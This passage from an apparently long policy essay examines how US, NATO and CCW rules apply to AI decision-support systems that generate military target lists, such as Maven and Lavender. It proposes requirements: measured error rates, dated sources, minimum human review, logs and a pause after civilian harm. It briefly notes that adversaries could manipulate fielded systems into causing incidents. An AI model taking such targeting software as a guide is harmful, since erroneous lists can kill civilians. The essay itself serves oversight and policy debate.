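On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. As of early December there is no public sign of a revised directive, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The latest public text is the January 2023 version.

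Other parts of the memorandum could matter more for target lists. It ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing that AI. Neither order is limited to weapons, so both could apply to Maven. Officials have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not learn whether the methods measure the share of wrong entries on a list.

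A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff were responsible for civilian harm from such systems. He thus treated bad recommendations, as well as malfunctioning weapons, as a danger that the directive should address.

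CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of autonomous weapons to include the software that commands them, since that software may be what decides whom to strike. CSIS wants the United States to field more autonomy, and argues that assurance rules should cover whatever makes the decision, not just the drone. But its proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It would still exclude a target list that an officer approves, however quickly.

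In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, which is closer to what an investigator would need. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require realistic testing and set up a repository of failures and near misses. These requirements might not apply to Maven, depending on which systems the final law covers. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would not forbid its use in choosing nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill proposed to ban.

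Rules also need staff to enforce them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The White House has asked for faster adoption of AI, while the budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's main operational testing office by two-thirds.

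### Geneva in November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

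The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Løvold describes how the supporters made concessions through the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", though it already left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

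States agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss reasonably argue that the consensus rule prevented a stronger agreement, but that rule also lets Russia or the United States block a protocol in 2028.

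Even a treaty that fulfilled the mandate would not have covered most of the cases in Gaza and Iran, because the mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons. At Minab, for example, officers chose the coordinates before the missiles were launched. The director of Stop Killer Robots included "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies she wanted states to address, but a treaty would need a wider definition to cover it.

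### Whether to include lists

Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states at least consider a separate process.

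The case for including target lists starts with the risks they share with autonomous weapons. The same classifier can run in a drone or fill a candidate list, and a tired reviewer can become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver of system recommendations". Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 vehicles as targets and is wrong about 100. An autonomous weapon that attacked them all would make 100 mistakes. If people reviewing a list removed only ten of the wrong entries, 90 would remain, yet the weapon could need two rounds of senior approval and the list none. If they removed 95, the different treatment would make sense. Whether it is justified therefore depends on how well reviewers catch errors, which neither definition measures.

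The formal boundary can also obscure who chose the target. Officers approved the strike at Minab, so a person selected the school in the directive's sense. A record of only their approval would omit Maven's reported recommendation and the old label behind it.

The law already binds the person who approves an attack, including through the duty to verify the target, so careless approval is already unlawful. An officer can also still reject an entry. Opponents can therefore argue that a new rule would add nothing except a reason to blame the software. But a new rule could specify which errors a military should measure and when it should measure them again, which the duty to verify does not do.

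A harder objection is that the rule's scope is difficult to define. A rule covering everything that informs a targeting decision would include maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts, while one that exempts databases might exempt Lavender, which the Israeli military calls "simply a database". A workable definition could depend on whether the software marks, labels or ranks a particular person or object as a candidate for attack. This would cover Maven's yellow boxes but not an ordinary map. A language model that summarises a report by writing that a building houses a radar would be a borderline case. The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the school would probably fall outside the definition because people typed it in, so the rule would also have to cover the records that the software uses.

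The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The United States issued it in November 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It calls for testing, auditable methods and training to reduce automation bias. But it is not legally binding, and it sets no maximum error rate or minimum review for a target list.

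### What a rule for lists could require

Five requirements would deal with failures in the earlier cases. Some exist in part, mostly as general principles.

| Requirement | Closest existing or proposed rule | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tested error rates | The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require testing of its AI | A duty to measure the precision of each list |
| Dated sources | The same principles call for auditable data sources, and Denmark expects several kinds of information on a target | A date after which an entry lapses |
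| Minimum review | US and NATO procedures have people validate planned targets | A minimum amount of fresh evidence |
| Logs | The Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection | The force of law when the committee approved it |
| A pause after grave civilian harm | The Pentagon's principles require the ability to switch off AI that behaves in unintended ways | A duty to stop after civilian deaths |

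The United States has adopted testing and auditable data as principles, and Denmark's manual contains part of a rule on sources. The White House memorandum does not require a minimum review or a pause. Other militaries may have such rules in unpublished orders.

The directive offers a useful model for handling error rates. It requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. A full senior review would be too slow for models that generate target lists if companies retrain them within days, as they did for Ukraine. Checking a fresh sample of entries would be more practical. Testers would need to check about 385 entries against reliable evidence to measure a precision of about 90% to within three percentage points. Where they cannot find that evidence, as with the NSA's couriers, the military would have to admit that it does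 not know the error rate.

A rule on dated sources should measure an entry's age from the latest evidence that supports its label, because staff had "revalidated" the Minab site several times without correcting it. If each of 10,000 fixed sites took half an hour to check once a year, the work would need about three full-time analysts. Unchecked entries would come off the list until someone checked them. The rule would be the cheapest of the five requirements and the one most likely to have saved the school.

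The time spent on an entry shows little about how well it was checked, so a rule on minimum review would work better if it required at least one recent source that the software had not used. The rule would need an exception for emergencies. The directive already exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exception here would cover a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, but not a strike on a suspected junior militant at home with his family.

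The pause is the hardest to design. An enemy could stage or exaggerate civilian deaths to trigger it. Gallego similarly warns that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents so that allies withdraw access to their bases. The military's own first assessment would be a safer trigger than an enemy's claim. After Minab, that assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. The pause could also be limited to entries with the same weakness, which after Minab would have meant fixed sites with old records.
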